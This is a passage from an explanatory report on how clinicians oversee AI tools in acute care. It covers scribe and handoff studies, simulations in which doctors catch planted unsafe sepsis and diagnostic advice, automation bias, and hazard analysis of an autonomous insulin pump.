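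Suppose an LLM drafts the note for the feverish 74-year-old woman as she moves to intensive care, and it correctly lists "blood cultures pending". A nurse reads the plan back over the telephone: "So you'll call us with the culture results?" The emergency doctor had assumed the laboratory would call intensive care. Neither knew they had misunderstood each other until the nurse said her version aloud, and better wording in the note would not have exposed the problem.

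A draft might still help this conversation by giving both people the facts in advance, leaving more time for questions. It might also replace the conversation if a busy department decides that a complete note makes the call unnecessary. None of the studies of drafted handoff notes measured which happens.

In *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians. Many said that passing information from caller to dispatcher to crew was like "a game of telephone". One had gone to calls for abdominal pain and found patients in cardiac arrest. Another described hearing "unresponsive" over the radio and reading "seizures" in the dispatch notes seconds later. Crews learn to distrust what they are told and assess everything again when they arrive.

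At the hospital, the ambulance crew has to reconstruct the whole case from memory. One clinician said that during the drive the crew has to remember how they found the patient, what is wrong, what they have done and why someone called. Radio messages also drop out, such as when the ambulance goes under a bridge. An AI draft built from the monitor readings and the crew's speech could plausibly preserve much of this information. But unless somebody deletes it, the dispatcher's first description could also stay in the draft long after the crew knew it was wrong.

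Other losses have little to do with memory. A paramedic told Hou and colleagues that hospital staff sometimes don't take crews seriously and direct a patient to the waiting room, so the crew has to argue. The outcome depends partly on whether the nurses know the paramedic. In another account, a clinician at a remote scene wanted a helicopter but could reach the paramedic in charge only through someone else. The paramedic, who had not seen the patient, refused. The intermediary had passed on the facts, but the clinician and the paramedic could not question each other, and a drafted report would not change that.

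These interviews were with volunteers, about half of them basic-level technicians with an average of two and a half years' experience. They are good evidence of where information gets lost, but not of how often. Participants also described almost no experience with AI. One technician mentioned dispatch software that uses AI to interpret callers and complained that it ends up asking a few very basic questions. Participants' other comments about AI were mostly hopes or fears.

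### Scribes on intensive care rounds

An ambient scribe listens to a conversation, transcribes it and turns the transcript into a draft note. Most of the evidence about scribes comes from outpatient clinics, where one doctor talks to one patient in a quiet room. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Xi, 2026) summarises a trial that compared two scribes with ordinary note-writing in such clinics. In the trial, both scribes improved some measures related to burnout but kept producing clinically significant inaccuracies. In acute care, the emergency department pilot at St George's has reported time savings, but nobody has yet published comparable results from intensive care rounds.

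Jalilian, Manafi and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit*, asked 52 clinicians at two Los Angeles hospitals, including senior doctors, trainees, nurses and respiratory therapists, what they expected from an AI scribe. None of their intensive care units used one at the time, so their comments about the scribe are predictions, although they described their current work from experience. The interviewer demonstrated a scribe at the start, which may have made participants more enthusiastic.

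Their account of current work is fairly bleak. Doctors finish notes at home, and the notes leave out much of what the team discussed, including, according to one nurse, "why we're thinking what we're thinking". Staff at these hospitals write no note about many handoffs, which troubled one trainee because details discussed at the bedside never reach the record.

Participants thought rounds would suit an AI scribe because the team goes through the patient's organ systems in a fixed order, and software can sort such a conversation into a structured note. They said the same of the handoff from the operating room, which follows a checklist. They also wanted help documenting conversations about the goals of treatment, although these have little structure, because existing notes often don't explain why a patient chose not to be resuscitated.

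A scribe can capture reasoning only if someone says it aloud. It can record a doctor's explanation that the kidneys are failing because the patient is short of fluid. But if she looks at how hard the patient is breathing and says only "let's leave the tube in today", the scribe can record her decision but not the reason for it. Some participants expected to have to "narrate" more, which implies that a good deal of reasoning now goes unspoken. More narration could also help trainees and nurses, who can't hear unspoken reasoning either, but it could lengthen rounds that are already long.

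A respiratory therapist thought recording rounds could make people describe cases less frankly, and a trainee compared it to being watched in a panopticon, a prison designed for constant surveillance. Others expected fewer careless remarks and more precise language. Both effects could occur, probably in different people. A senior doctor loses little by speaking more formally, but a junior nurse who already hesitates to question a dose may hesitate more if there is a transcript. Hospitals would therefore have to decide before the first recorded round who can hear the recordings. Consent is also difficult because specialists and relatives join and leave throughout. Jalilian and colleagues suggest a visible signal that shows when the scribe is recording.

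Clinician review may be less reliable than participants believed. They saw themselves as responsible for the note's accuracy and insisted on reviewing it, and few worried that colleagues would neglect this. In the paediatric trial, clinicians reviewed the drafts and edited most of them but still missed 16 of 22 wrong expansions. Intensive care rounds are full of abbreviations, background noise and overlapping speech, so a scribe there would probably make more mistakes of the type that reviewers miss.

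When AI drafts a note, doctors may also miss out on the thinking that writing it involves, and checking the finished note would not reveal this. One senior doctor called writing notes painful but said it helped to "crystallize my thinking". *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar in emergency medicine, where doctors routinely compress a patient's history into a single sentence. This takes mental effort and supports quick decisions. A doctor who edits a good draft gets the sentence without making that effort, but whether she then understands the patient less well is unknown. The concern is based on what some doctors say about themselves, and others may think better when they aren't taking notes. One participant expected the scribe to let her "just pay attention to the conversation".

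Hospitals could use both approaches in the same note. The senior doctor who valued writing was talking mainly about the short assessment she adds to the team's longer daily note. A scribe could draft the long note from the round, and the doctor could write the assessment herself before seeing the draft. Any disagreement between the draft and her assessment would then be worth checking.

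## Simulated emergencies: how clinicians and teams handle wrong AI advice

Researchers use simulations to study how clinicians respond to dangerous AI advice, because giving such advice to clinicians who are treating real patients would be unethical. In a simulation, researchers can plant a wrong dose or diagnosis, give every participant the same patient, and record what people say and where they look. The simplest simulations are vignettes, written cases that a doctor reads on a screen. The most elaborate take place in a mock ward, with working monitors, a nurse and a mannequin that has a pulse.

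### Teams that consulted a ventilator

Most experiments pair one doctor with one tool. Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teaming*, instead observed 45 teams of four intensive care doctors and nurses at a Swiss teaching hospital. No team had worked together before. Each had to diagnose and treat a simulated patient with a heart attack, multiple injuries or septic shock.

The "AI agent" was a ventilator that automatically adjusts a patient's breathing support using measurements such as oxygen levels and muscle activity. Every participant had used it for at least six months. Consulting it presumably meant reading its display, since it didn't suggest diagnoses.

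The researchers wanted to know whether teams made the AI tool part of their transactive memory, the shared understanding of who knows what. When the feverish 74-year-old woman reaches intensive care, the doctor doesn't need to remember how much fluid she has had if the nurse is known to remember it. An AI tool complicates this because staff often can't tell what information it has. For example, they may not know whether a sepsis score includes a blood result from ten minutes ago.

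Bienefeld and colleagues also studied speaking up, which they defined as voicing information that contradicts what the team is saying or doing. An observer watched the videos and sorted 9,850 remarks and actions into five categories: asking a colleague, consulting the AI, using other equipment, proposing a new hypothesis and speaking up. A second observer coded a tenth of the material as a check. Two senior physicians scored each team's treatment against a checklist, and the researchers split the teams into two groups at the median score.

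The analysis then looked at what came immediately after each event. Suppose a recording contains 1,000 events, and in 100 of them someone consults the AI and in 50 someone speaks up. If the order were random, someone would speak up directly after about five of the consultations. If it happened 12 times, the z-score, which measures how far a count is from what chance would produce, would be a little over 3. Scores above 1.96 or below −1.96 are statistically significant.

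| Sequence | Higher-performing teams | Lower-performing teams |
|---|---|---|
| Consult AI, then new hypothesis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Consult AI, then speak up | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Ask colleague, then new hypothesis | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Ask colleague, then speak up | −2.06 | −1.92 |

Both groups showed each of the five behaviors about equally often. But in the better teams, people challenged a colleague just after consulting the AI tool much more often than chance would predict. Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that staff find it easier to voice a doubt when it comes from the tool because they fear blame less. The designers of Stanford's deterioration alert hoped for the same effect. Bienefeld and colleagues also warn that people might hide behind the technology and stop voicing their own doubts.

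The result for speaking up is more convincing. By a rough calculation, the gap between 3.01 and 1.55 could easily be chance. The paper gives a p-value of 0.012 for the score of 1.55, but the correct value is about 0.12. The study was also observational, so skilled teams may simply read a ventilator well and speak up readily. The negative scores after asking a colleague may be less worrying than they look, because a colleague usually answers and the analysis counted only the next event.

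Unlike a ventilator, AI software can give clinicians advice. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* cites research showing that people in human-AI teams keep their exchanges minimal and task-focused, and elaborate less on what they know.

GutGPT is closer to the tools hospitals are now buying. It combines a chatbot tuned to clinical guidelines with a dashboard of patient data to help teams decide whether to discharge, observe or admit someone with upper gut bleeding. Psychology Today's *When AI Joins the Medical Team* describes simulations that Rajashekar and colleagues ran with it in 2024. Participants found it usable, but doubts about its accuracy and reliability were the main barrier to adoption. The article opens with a senior resident typing questions while the rest of the team waits for the answer. Only the resident knows exactly what the chatbot was asked,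 which makes it hard for anyone else to challenge the reply.

### Doctors who could stop a dangerous dose

The AI Clinician, published in 2018 by a team led by Matthieu Komorowski, recommends treatment for sepsis. It learned from the records of past intensive care patients which doses of fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) were associated with better outcomes. Doctors don't know the ideal doses for an individual patient, so they can't check its advice against a correct answer.

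*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested how doctors respond to such advice. The team included three of the AI Clinician's developers, but the researchers wrote the recommendations themselves rather than using the system's output.

One at a time, 38 intensive care physicians assessed six simulated patients with sepsis in a mock ward in London. For each patient, they could examine a mannequin, read the chart and question a nurse played by a member of the research team. They prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for the next hour, saw the AI's recommended doses on a screen and then prescribed again. They also said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

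Four of the six recommendations were safe. The other two involved extreme doses, such as a steep increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The study's headline figure of 92% also includes cases where physicians did not stop an unsafe recommendation but asked for a senior opinion. If only the stopped recommendations are counted as caught, about 13 of the 76 unsafe ones would have gone ahead.

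Doctors also asked for a second opinion more often after seeing an unsafe recommendation, in 57% of cases compared with 40% before seeing any advice. Junior doctors asked far more often than senior ones. This is encouraging, but asking took no effort in the simulation, whereas at night in a real hospital it can mean waking a colleague.

In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse then tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave way and accepted a dangerous recommendation they had just stopped. That is too few to give a reliable rate, but it shows that a colleague can talk a doctor out of a correct override. The experiment did not include a nurse who argued against unsafe advice, as Adam Hart says he did in Nevada, so its results don't show how many of the 13 missed recommendations such a nurse would have caught.

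Two features of the design probably made the unsafe doses easier to catch. The researchers chose extreme doses, which they concede may have inflated the stopping rate. The doctors had also committed to their own dose before they saw the AI's, so a very different number would have stood out. A hospital could copy the second feature by hiding the AI's advice until the doctor has entered a plan, though this would take some time.

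### Explanations that doctors rated highly but barely used

Developers often propose explanations as a safeguard, on the theory that a doctor who sees why the software chose a dose can spot faulty reasoning. The screen in the London simulation showed four kinds at once:

- a sentence on how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives
- the predicted change in the patient's risk of death
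- the five measurements that mattered most
- the three past cases that had most influenced the advice

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, analysed recordings from 19 of the physicians, who wore gaze-tracking glasses. Their eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. The explanations got slightly more attention in the unsafe cases, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers acknowledge that the sample was too small to rule out a real difference.

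Afterwards, the doctors rated the usefulness of explanations in general at 3.2 out of 4. Their ratings of the four types did not match how much they had looked at each one, so a hospital would learn little about whether its doctors used a tool's explanations by asking whether they liked them.

The doctors also did not go back to the chart or the monitor to work out what was wrong with an unsafe recommendation. They had assessed the patient only minutes before, so this is not necessarily a sign of poor checking. A doctor who already knows that the blood pressure is high can reject a large dose of vasopressor without looking again.

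Earlier experiments with written cases give little more support for AI explanations. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians deliberately biased AI models to help them diagnose acute respiratory failure. According to Festor and colleagues, work on diagnosis with biased models showed that explanations did not help physicians identify those models. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations can sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

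### Advice that is merely poor

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested bad advice that is harder to recognise than an extreme overdose. They used real output from a model that performs well on average but badly on complicated patients.

For each patient, the model finds the 100 most similar moments in past patients' records and groups them by the treatment given. It recommends whichever of 12 combinations of fluid and vasopressor had the lowest death rate. On the records of 6,928 patients, its choices looked better than the treating doctors'. That advantage disappeared for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, and for those whose plausible treatments differed widely. One likely reason is that 100 comparisons are too few to split among 12 treatments. If doctors had used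 all 12 equally often, each death rate would come from about eight patients, and one extra death would move it by 12 percentage points.

The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians four to six complex cases each in an online study. A panel of five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. Each physician saw one of three forms of advice, except in one case that they handled without advice.

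| Advice shown | Chose a top-rated treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The tool performed poorly on its own, and physicians who saw a single recommendation from it did far better, which is good evidence of useful oversight. After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, however, these physicians did not do significantly better than those with no advice, so the study doesn't show that the tool helped them.

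The single recommendation still led some physicians towards poor treatment choices. Physicians who saw it chose exactly what it proposed 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians, and the effect was about as strong when the advice was poor. Others chose a similar treatment, for instance by accepting the fluid but changing the vasopressor. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman and colleagues, 2023) had reported the same behaviour among intensive care clinicians who thought aloud while considering the AI Clinician's advice on four patients.

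The researchers think that surprising advice made physicians reconsider the case and choose a better treatment. One physician wrote that it felt "like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". But only seven of the 158 who left comments described thinking harder. With just six cases, the best treatments may have happened to be next to the model's poor recommendations, so that any pull towards the advice would have led some physicians to the right answer. Consistent with this, when the advice was poor, physicians who chose a neighbouring treatment were far more likely to be right than those who chose one further away. An experiment with many more cases could distinguish between the two explanations.

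A single recommendation worked at least as well as several options, although designers had expected that offering several would encourage independent thought. Some physicians were frustrated to get opposing options with similar confidence, and many of those shown options to avoid wanted to know what to do instead.

### Planted errors in a chatbot's diagnosis

Chatbots present a similar problem, but their prose is more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*, April 2026) reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three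 of the six suggestions.

Physicians whose chatbot suggestions were all sound scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose suggestions included planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points, averaged over all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound suggestions, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the other three. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the chatbot. The training course evidently did not fully protect them from the errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

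The trial also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether bad advice leaves doctors worse off than no advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study that suggests it can. In that study, wrong AI advice lowered the accuracy of 223 health professionals below their own baseline. The review also reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to check.

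Warnings can recover some of the loss. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians saw suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw the chatbot's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three LLMs from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

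This inexpensive safeguard is worth testing further, but the trial probably overstates how well it works. The researchers inserted the errors by hand, so the other three models had no particular reason to make the same ones. In real use, a misleading lab result or an unusual presentation that leads one model to a wrong answer may well lead the others to it too, and the light would turn green when the doctor needed a warning.

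### Could checking make good advice worse?

Most of these experiments deliberately included a large share of bad advice. If a tool is usually right, and right more often than the person checking it, most of that person's disagreements with it will be mistakes. Human oversight could then worsen outcomes, as the opinion piece in *JAMA* warned.

The first evidence for this came from a trial that used written cases, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Physicians gained almost nothing from an LLM that outperformed them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that they scored 76% with the LLM and 74% without it, and that the LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

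Two papers in *Science* in 2026 extended the comparison between AI and doctors to emergency patients. In April, Brodeur and colleagues tested o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, on the records of 76 patients at an academic hospital in Boston. According to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, o1 identified the correct diagnosis at triage in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two attending physicians, a lead of about nine patients over the better physician. Some of the gap could be chance, but current models are stronger than o1, so the true gap today is probably wider.

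In October, Microsoft published results for MAI-DxO, which has several AI "doctors" debate a case. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes a test modeled on real diagnosis, in which the doctor or the AI refines a diagnosis step by step by asking questions and ordering tests, each of which adds to the estimated cost. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system got 80% of emergency cases right, against 47% for physicians. On very hard published cases, it scored 83%, against 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. The physicians were generalists, and a hospital would normally refer the hardest cases to specialists. This may partly explain the gap on those cases, but it explains the emergency result less well.

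A calculation with the London figures shows how checking AI advice could cause more mistakes than it prevents. Suppose 5 of every 100 recommendations are unsafe, and doctors stop 83% of the unsafe ones and 29% of the safe ones. They would prevent about four mistakes and reject about 28 safe recommendations. If every rejection of safe advice led to a mistake, checking would prevent more mistakes than it caused only if at least 26% of the advice was unsafe, and no hospital should use a tool with that error rate.

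But rejecting a safe dose of fluid rarely leads to a mistake, because the somewhat different dose the doctor gives instead is usually acceptable too. Festor and colleagues found that physicians with identical information prescribed widely varying doses, and the experts in Sivaraman and colleagues' study rated at least three treatments per case as somewhat likely to help. Preventing four extreme overdoses could easily be worth 28 slightly different prescriptions. The objection is stronger for diagnosis, where usually only one answer is right, so a doctor who rejects it is wrong.

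### What the bedside clinician can see

The usual reply is that the *Science* studies tested AI on written or simulated information, whereas a clinician at the bedside can see things nobody has recorded. In the April study, both the model and the two physicians worked from text. Gustavo Carneiro, one of the experts the Science Media Centre consulted, described the task as a blinded second opinion, which differs from treating the patient. The result shows that o1 reads a record better than a doctor does, but not that it would outperform the doctor in the room.

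The MAI-DxO evaluation was a simulation and did not establish any effect on patients, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Microsoft plans a hospital study.

Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment gives the reply some support. Their written cases included findings from physical examinations and scans that the model had not used, and the physicians improved greatly on the model's advice. The researchers didn't test whether the extra findings explained the improvement. They could do so by withholding those findings from half of the physicians and checking whether that group improves less on the advice.

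The reply has limits, though, because nurses and doctors record much of what they notice at the bedside. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) quotes Adam Rodman, a researcher on the April study, as saying that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". The clinician's advantage shrinks as scribes and sensors add to the record, and someone who never sees the patient, like Duke's relay nurse, has little advantage to begin with.

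The reply therefore supports some overrides better than others. A nurse who sees a dialysis catheter, or a man who is grey and sweating, has a specific fact that the tool may lack, and should be able to override the advice on that basis. A doctor who disagrees based on the same chart the software used has a weaker case, particularly about a diagnosis. Hospitals can ask staff to record their reasons, as Johns Hopkins did with triage nurses, but they shouldn't require a reason before staff can stop a dangerous treatment, because a clinician may sense that a patient is very ill before being able to say why.

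### What the mock ward leaves out

A mannequin is a poor substitute for a real patient. In the London eye-tracking data, doctors looked at every major object in the room more than chance would predict, except the mannequin. A mannequin can't turn grey or look frightened, so a simulation that uses one leaves out much of the information that the case for human oversight relies on, some of which an actor could convey.

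Simulation also leaves out fatigue. The London physicians had about seven minutes per patient, no time pressure and nobody else to look after. In Haifa, emergency doctors became less likely to open Shaked with each hour of a shift, and tired doctors may check advice less carefully too. Researchers could test this fairly easily by running the same cases at the start and end of a night shift.

Familiarity with a tool is harder to reproduce in a simulation. The London physicians saw one safe recommendation before any unsafe one could appear, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively. A doctor who has used a tool for a year with almost no bad experiences has much more reason to trust it. But long use could also help staff learn which patients a tool handles badly.

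The planted errors were far more common than real ones should be. A third of the recommendations in London were unsafe, as were half of the suggestions given to the misled physicians in Pakistan. Anyone who notices one glaring error is likely to start looking for others. If instead one recommendation in 500 were dangerous and a doctor saw ten per shift, the doctor would meet a dangerous one about every 50 shifts, after hundreds of acceptable ones. The 83% stopping rate may well be too high for that doctor, though it is the best available estimate for advice of this kind.

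Hospitals could get a more realistic figure by occasionally planting an error in routine training sessions with their own tools, while keeping nearly all the other advice correct. Staff would still face only the errors that somebody had thought to plant, which is one reason to do a hazard analysis before a tool reaches patients.

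## An autonomous infusion pump: finding hazards before deployment

In a hazard analysis, a team looks for ways a tool could harm patients before any patient depends on it. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* describes a project that did this for an imagined AI pump that delivers drugs into a vein. Sujan, Furniss and colleagues (2020) write in *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* that the project involved a safety consultancy, NHS Digital (then part of England's health service) and clinicians at Royal Derby Hospital. They cite an estimate of 237 million medication errors a year in England, and drugs given into a vein are particularly easy to get wrong.

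The pump was only a scenario. The project can therefore show how to search for hazards, but not how often they would occur.

### One patient, four versions of the task

The patient in the scenario is a 68-year-old with type 2 diabetes and sepsis from pneumonia who needs insulin through a pump. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, and too much can lower it enough to injure the brain. A sedated patient can't report symptoms of low blood sugar, such as shakiness.

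According to the York page, the project used four scenarios at different levels of automation. The 2020 paper and *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sujan, White and colleagues, 2022) together describe four versions of the insulin task, which are probably the same four scenarios.

| Version | Setting up the pump | Changing the dose |
|---|---|---|
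| Manual | Nurse checks about 70 pieces of information and programs the pump | Nurse reads each blood sugar result and follows the protocol |
| Automated | Barcodes confirm patient, nurse, prescription and syringe, and the pump programs itself | Pump follows a set protocol and calls the nurse if a known factor, such as steroids, may make it ineffective |
| Self-adjusting | As above | Pump measures blood sugar continuously and learns the patient's needs, within limits |
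| Self-adjusting, with a choice of protocol | As above, but the pump also picks the protocol | As above |

Most hospitals are far from the last two rows. *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* (Mamdani, Walker and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 9% to 15% of US hospitals have connected their pumps to electronic records. Without that connection, a pump cannot detect that a doctor has just prescribed steroids, which raise blood sugar.

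### FRAM: how staff really do the job

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) starts from how staff work on an ordinary day, which often differs from the written procedure. Analysts list the tasks involved, called functions, such as ordering insulin or checking the syringe. For each function they record six things: what triggers it, what it produces, what must be in place first, what resources it needs, what guides or limits it, and how much time is available. One function's output may trigger another, so the functions form a network. The analysts then ask how each function varies in practice and trace the effects through the network.

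*Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration* (Furniss, Nelson and colleagues, 2020) maps 38 functions at the Derby unit. A doctor is supposed to write a prescription before a nurse gives the drug, but in practice the doctor may give the order verbally and write the prescription afterwards. A doctor in an emergency may have no time to write, or an infusion may be about to run out while the doctor is on another ward. The nurse then weighs the risk of the drug and may continue it, expecting an order. This keeps treatment going, but the nurse must also make sure that the written order arrives.

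Because of that variation, a pump that always follows the rules can be hazardous. If it won't start without an electronic prescription, the patient may go without insulin while the nurse looks for a doctor, or staff may find a way around the requirement. Sujan and colleagues suggest letting the nurse override the requirement and having the system remind the doctor to complete the prescription. A team that looked only at the written procedure would miss this hazard, because in that procedure the prescription always comes first.

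FRAM can also show what a hospital might lose by automating a step. A second nurse is supposed to check each infusion, but at Derby the two nurses often work together instead of independently, which makes it a weaker check on the dose. Working together also lets them discuss the patient and notice whether a colleague is struggling. Replacing the second nurse with barcodes may improve the dose check but end these conversations.

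Furniss and colleagues deliberately left out ordinary failures, such as forgetting a step. They learned how the work was done mainly from clinicians on the project team, who described their own unit, and supplemented this with two walks through the process. An outsider who watched for several weeks might have seen variations that the staff no longer noticed.

### SHERPA: what can go wrong at each step

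The Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA) covers ordinary failures. Analysts break a task into small steps and check each one against a standard list of errors, such as leaving the step out, doing it too late, doing too much or too little, or doing it to the wrong object. For each plausible error, they record the consequences, the chances of catching it and ways to prevent it. The SAM team did this for the current process with an anaesthetist, an intensive care nurse and a pharmacist, then mapped the process as it would work with the autonomous pump.

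An analyst would list errors like those below for the step in which a nurse changes the insulin rate. The counts come from a simulation at Johns Hopkins in which nurses did 120 dose calculations by hand (Rosen, Romig and colleagues, *Smart agent system for insulin infusion protocol management*, 2021).

| Error | Count | Example, in units of insulin an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, wrong amount | 6 | Raised to 4 instead of 5 |
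| Wrong direction | 6 | Raised to 4.5 instead of lowered to 2.5 |
| No change when one was due | 5 | Left at 3.5 instead of lowered to 2.5 |
| Infusion stopped or paused wrongly | 2 | Stopped instead of raised to 3.5 |
| Unnecessary change | 1 | Lowered to 0.5 instead of left at 1 |

An autonomous pump would do this calculation for the nurse, but it would add other steps, such as answering the pump's alarm, and the same list of errors applies to those. An intensive care patient may have 6 to 12 infusions running at once, so a nurse in a hurry could take manual control of the wrong pump. Showing the drug's name in large type on the pump that is sounding would reduce that risk cheaply.

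SHERPA is weaker at finding problems that don't involve an error. For example, if the pump won't start and a nurse goes to find a doctor, the patient has to wait even though the nurse has done every step correctly.

### Twenty nurses and an insulin protocol

The Johns Hopkins simulation compared the hospital's manual protocol with software that took the blood sugar values from the record and calculated the dose. The nurse could accept or change the dose before confirming it at the pump. Each of 20 critical care nurses handled 12 simulated patients, six with each method.

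| | Manual | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rate set | 20 of 120 (17%) | 0 of 120 |
| Average time per patient | 82.6 seconds | 53.6 seconds |

No errors occurred in 120 attempts with the software, though the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. The advantage over manual dosing is clear, but its size is less certain. Rosen and colleagues left out the second nurse's check, which would have caught some of the manual errors, and they counted any departure from the protocol as an error, even one of half a unit an hour.

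The simulation provides little evidence about oversight. The researchers excluded patients whose blood sugar was so high or low that the nurse would have to pause the infusion or leave the protocol, and they didn't plant any software faults. The remaining tasks were mostly looking up numbers and doing arithmetic, which software should do better than people. After a second round with the software, the nurses trusted it more than the manual method. Their trust was reasonable, since the software had worked every time, but it could make them slower to notice a failure months later. To test oversight, the study would have needed something like the London experiments, which used dangerous sepsis advice to test how doctors respond to a bad dose.

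### SMART: recording the hazard and its controls

Once a team has found a hazard, somebody has to deal with it. NHS Digital's SMART approach links a map of the care process to a record of each hazard, its causes, its possible effects and the controls against it. An entry for the insulin pump might look like this:

| Part of the record | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Pump can't control the patient's blood sugar and nobody takes over in time |
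| Causes | Patient's insulin needs change; insulin isn't reaching the vein; nurse misses or misunderstands the alarm |
| Possible effects | Long period of high blood sugar, or a sudden dangerous drop |
| Controls | Upper limit on the dose; early warning; second person alerted if nobody responds; staff training |

A record like this gives the hospital something to check before launch and again afterwards. Controls such as "raise an alarm" and "train staff" can look adequate just because they are written down, but most of the controls in this entry work only if a nurse understands the situation soon enough to act. The team therefore has to design the handover from pump to nurse as carefully as the dosing.

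### What the pump must tell the nurse

Sujan and colleagues divide the handover into four decisions: when the pump should hand over, to whom, how and with what information. In their example, the pump predicts that it will fail to control the patient's blood sugar. It puts an alert in the electronic record, sounds an alarm and prompts the nurse to take over. The nurse can see the reason for the alert, the insulin given so far and the forecast.

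It is difficult to decide when the pump should hand over to a clinician. In an interview for the project in 2019, a member of the hospital's education staff described a plan to give one or two millilitres of insulin an hour, with a maximum of perhaps four. If the pump is already at four and the blood sugar hasn't moved from a very high 25 after 15 minutes, it isn't obvious whether the pump should go to six, go to eight or call somebody. An early alarm gives the nurse more time but will more often be unnecessary. The nurse would also have to notice it among the existing alarms, which can exceed 1,000 per person per shift in intensive care, according to one estimate cited by Sujan and colleagues.

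The content of the message matters just as much. Suppose the pump has raised the dose three times and the blood sugar is still climbing. Steroids may have made the patient resistant to insulin, or the line may have come loose and the insulin is soaking into the sheets. The pump may record much the same readings either way. If the screen shows only a high blood sugar and an instruction to take over, the nurse may well raise the dose again. If the line was loose and somebody then reconnects it, the patient gets far too much insulin. A safer screen would show the recent doses and readings together, make it obvious that the patient hasn't responded, and prompt the nurse to check the line first.

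The pump's alerts should usually go to the bedside nurse, since Derby generally has one for each patient. But when that nurse takes a break, the colleague covering from the next bed knows the patient least and needs the fullest explanation. If the patient needs more insulin than the protocol allows, a doctor must also be involved. Stanford's deterioration alert, which goes to the nurse and doctor together, may be a better model here than Duke's chain of telephone calls.

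A developer also has to decide what the pump does until somebody answers, which the four decisions don't cover. Stopping the insulin lets the blood sugar rise further, while continuing at a high rate is dangerous if the sensor is wrong. No single default is safe for all drugs. Suddenly stopping noradrenaline, which keeps up the blood pressure of very sick patients, could kill a patient within minutes.

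A nurse who receives a perfect message may still not have adjusted insulin by hand for weeks. Sujan and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment with 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots' manual control was mostly intact, but they had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually did for them, such as tracking their position without a map display. Nurses might likewise still be able to program a pump but be slow to work out why a patient's blood sugar is rising. Hospitals could test this by including pump failures in routine training.

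### What 26 people expected of the pump

In 2019, Sujan and colleagues interviewed four former intensive care patients, 13 hospital staff, five technology developers and four people who worked in regulation or standards. The interviewees discussed the insulin scenario, so their views of the autonomous pump are predictions.

Several participants thought AI would free up nurses' time. One intensive care nurse, who adjusts the pumps while assessing the patient, disagreed and said automation "would probably only free up seconds". The Johns Hopkins figures are consistent with that estimate. The software saved 29 seconds per adjustment, or about 12 minutes a day for a patient whose dose needs changing every hour. Adjusting the pump also gives the nurse a reason to look at the patient and talk, and all four patients said they valued the nurses' company. A hospital that counts the 12 minutes as a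 saving should at least find out how nurses spend that time instead.

The education staff member said the pump would need to account for steroids, adrenaline, when feeding starts or stops, and whether the patient's other drugs come dissolved in sugar solution. A developer could easily leave the sugar solution out of a model, because it doesn't appear in a blood sugar protocol.

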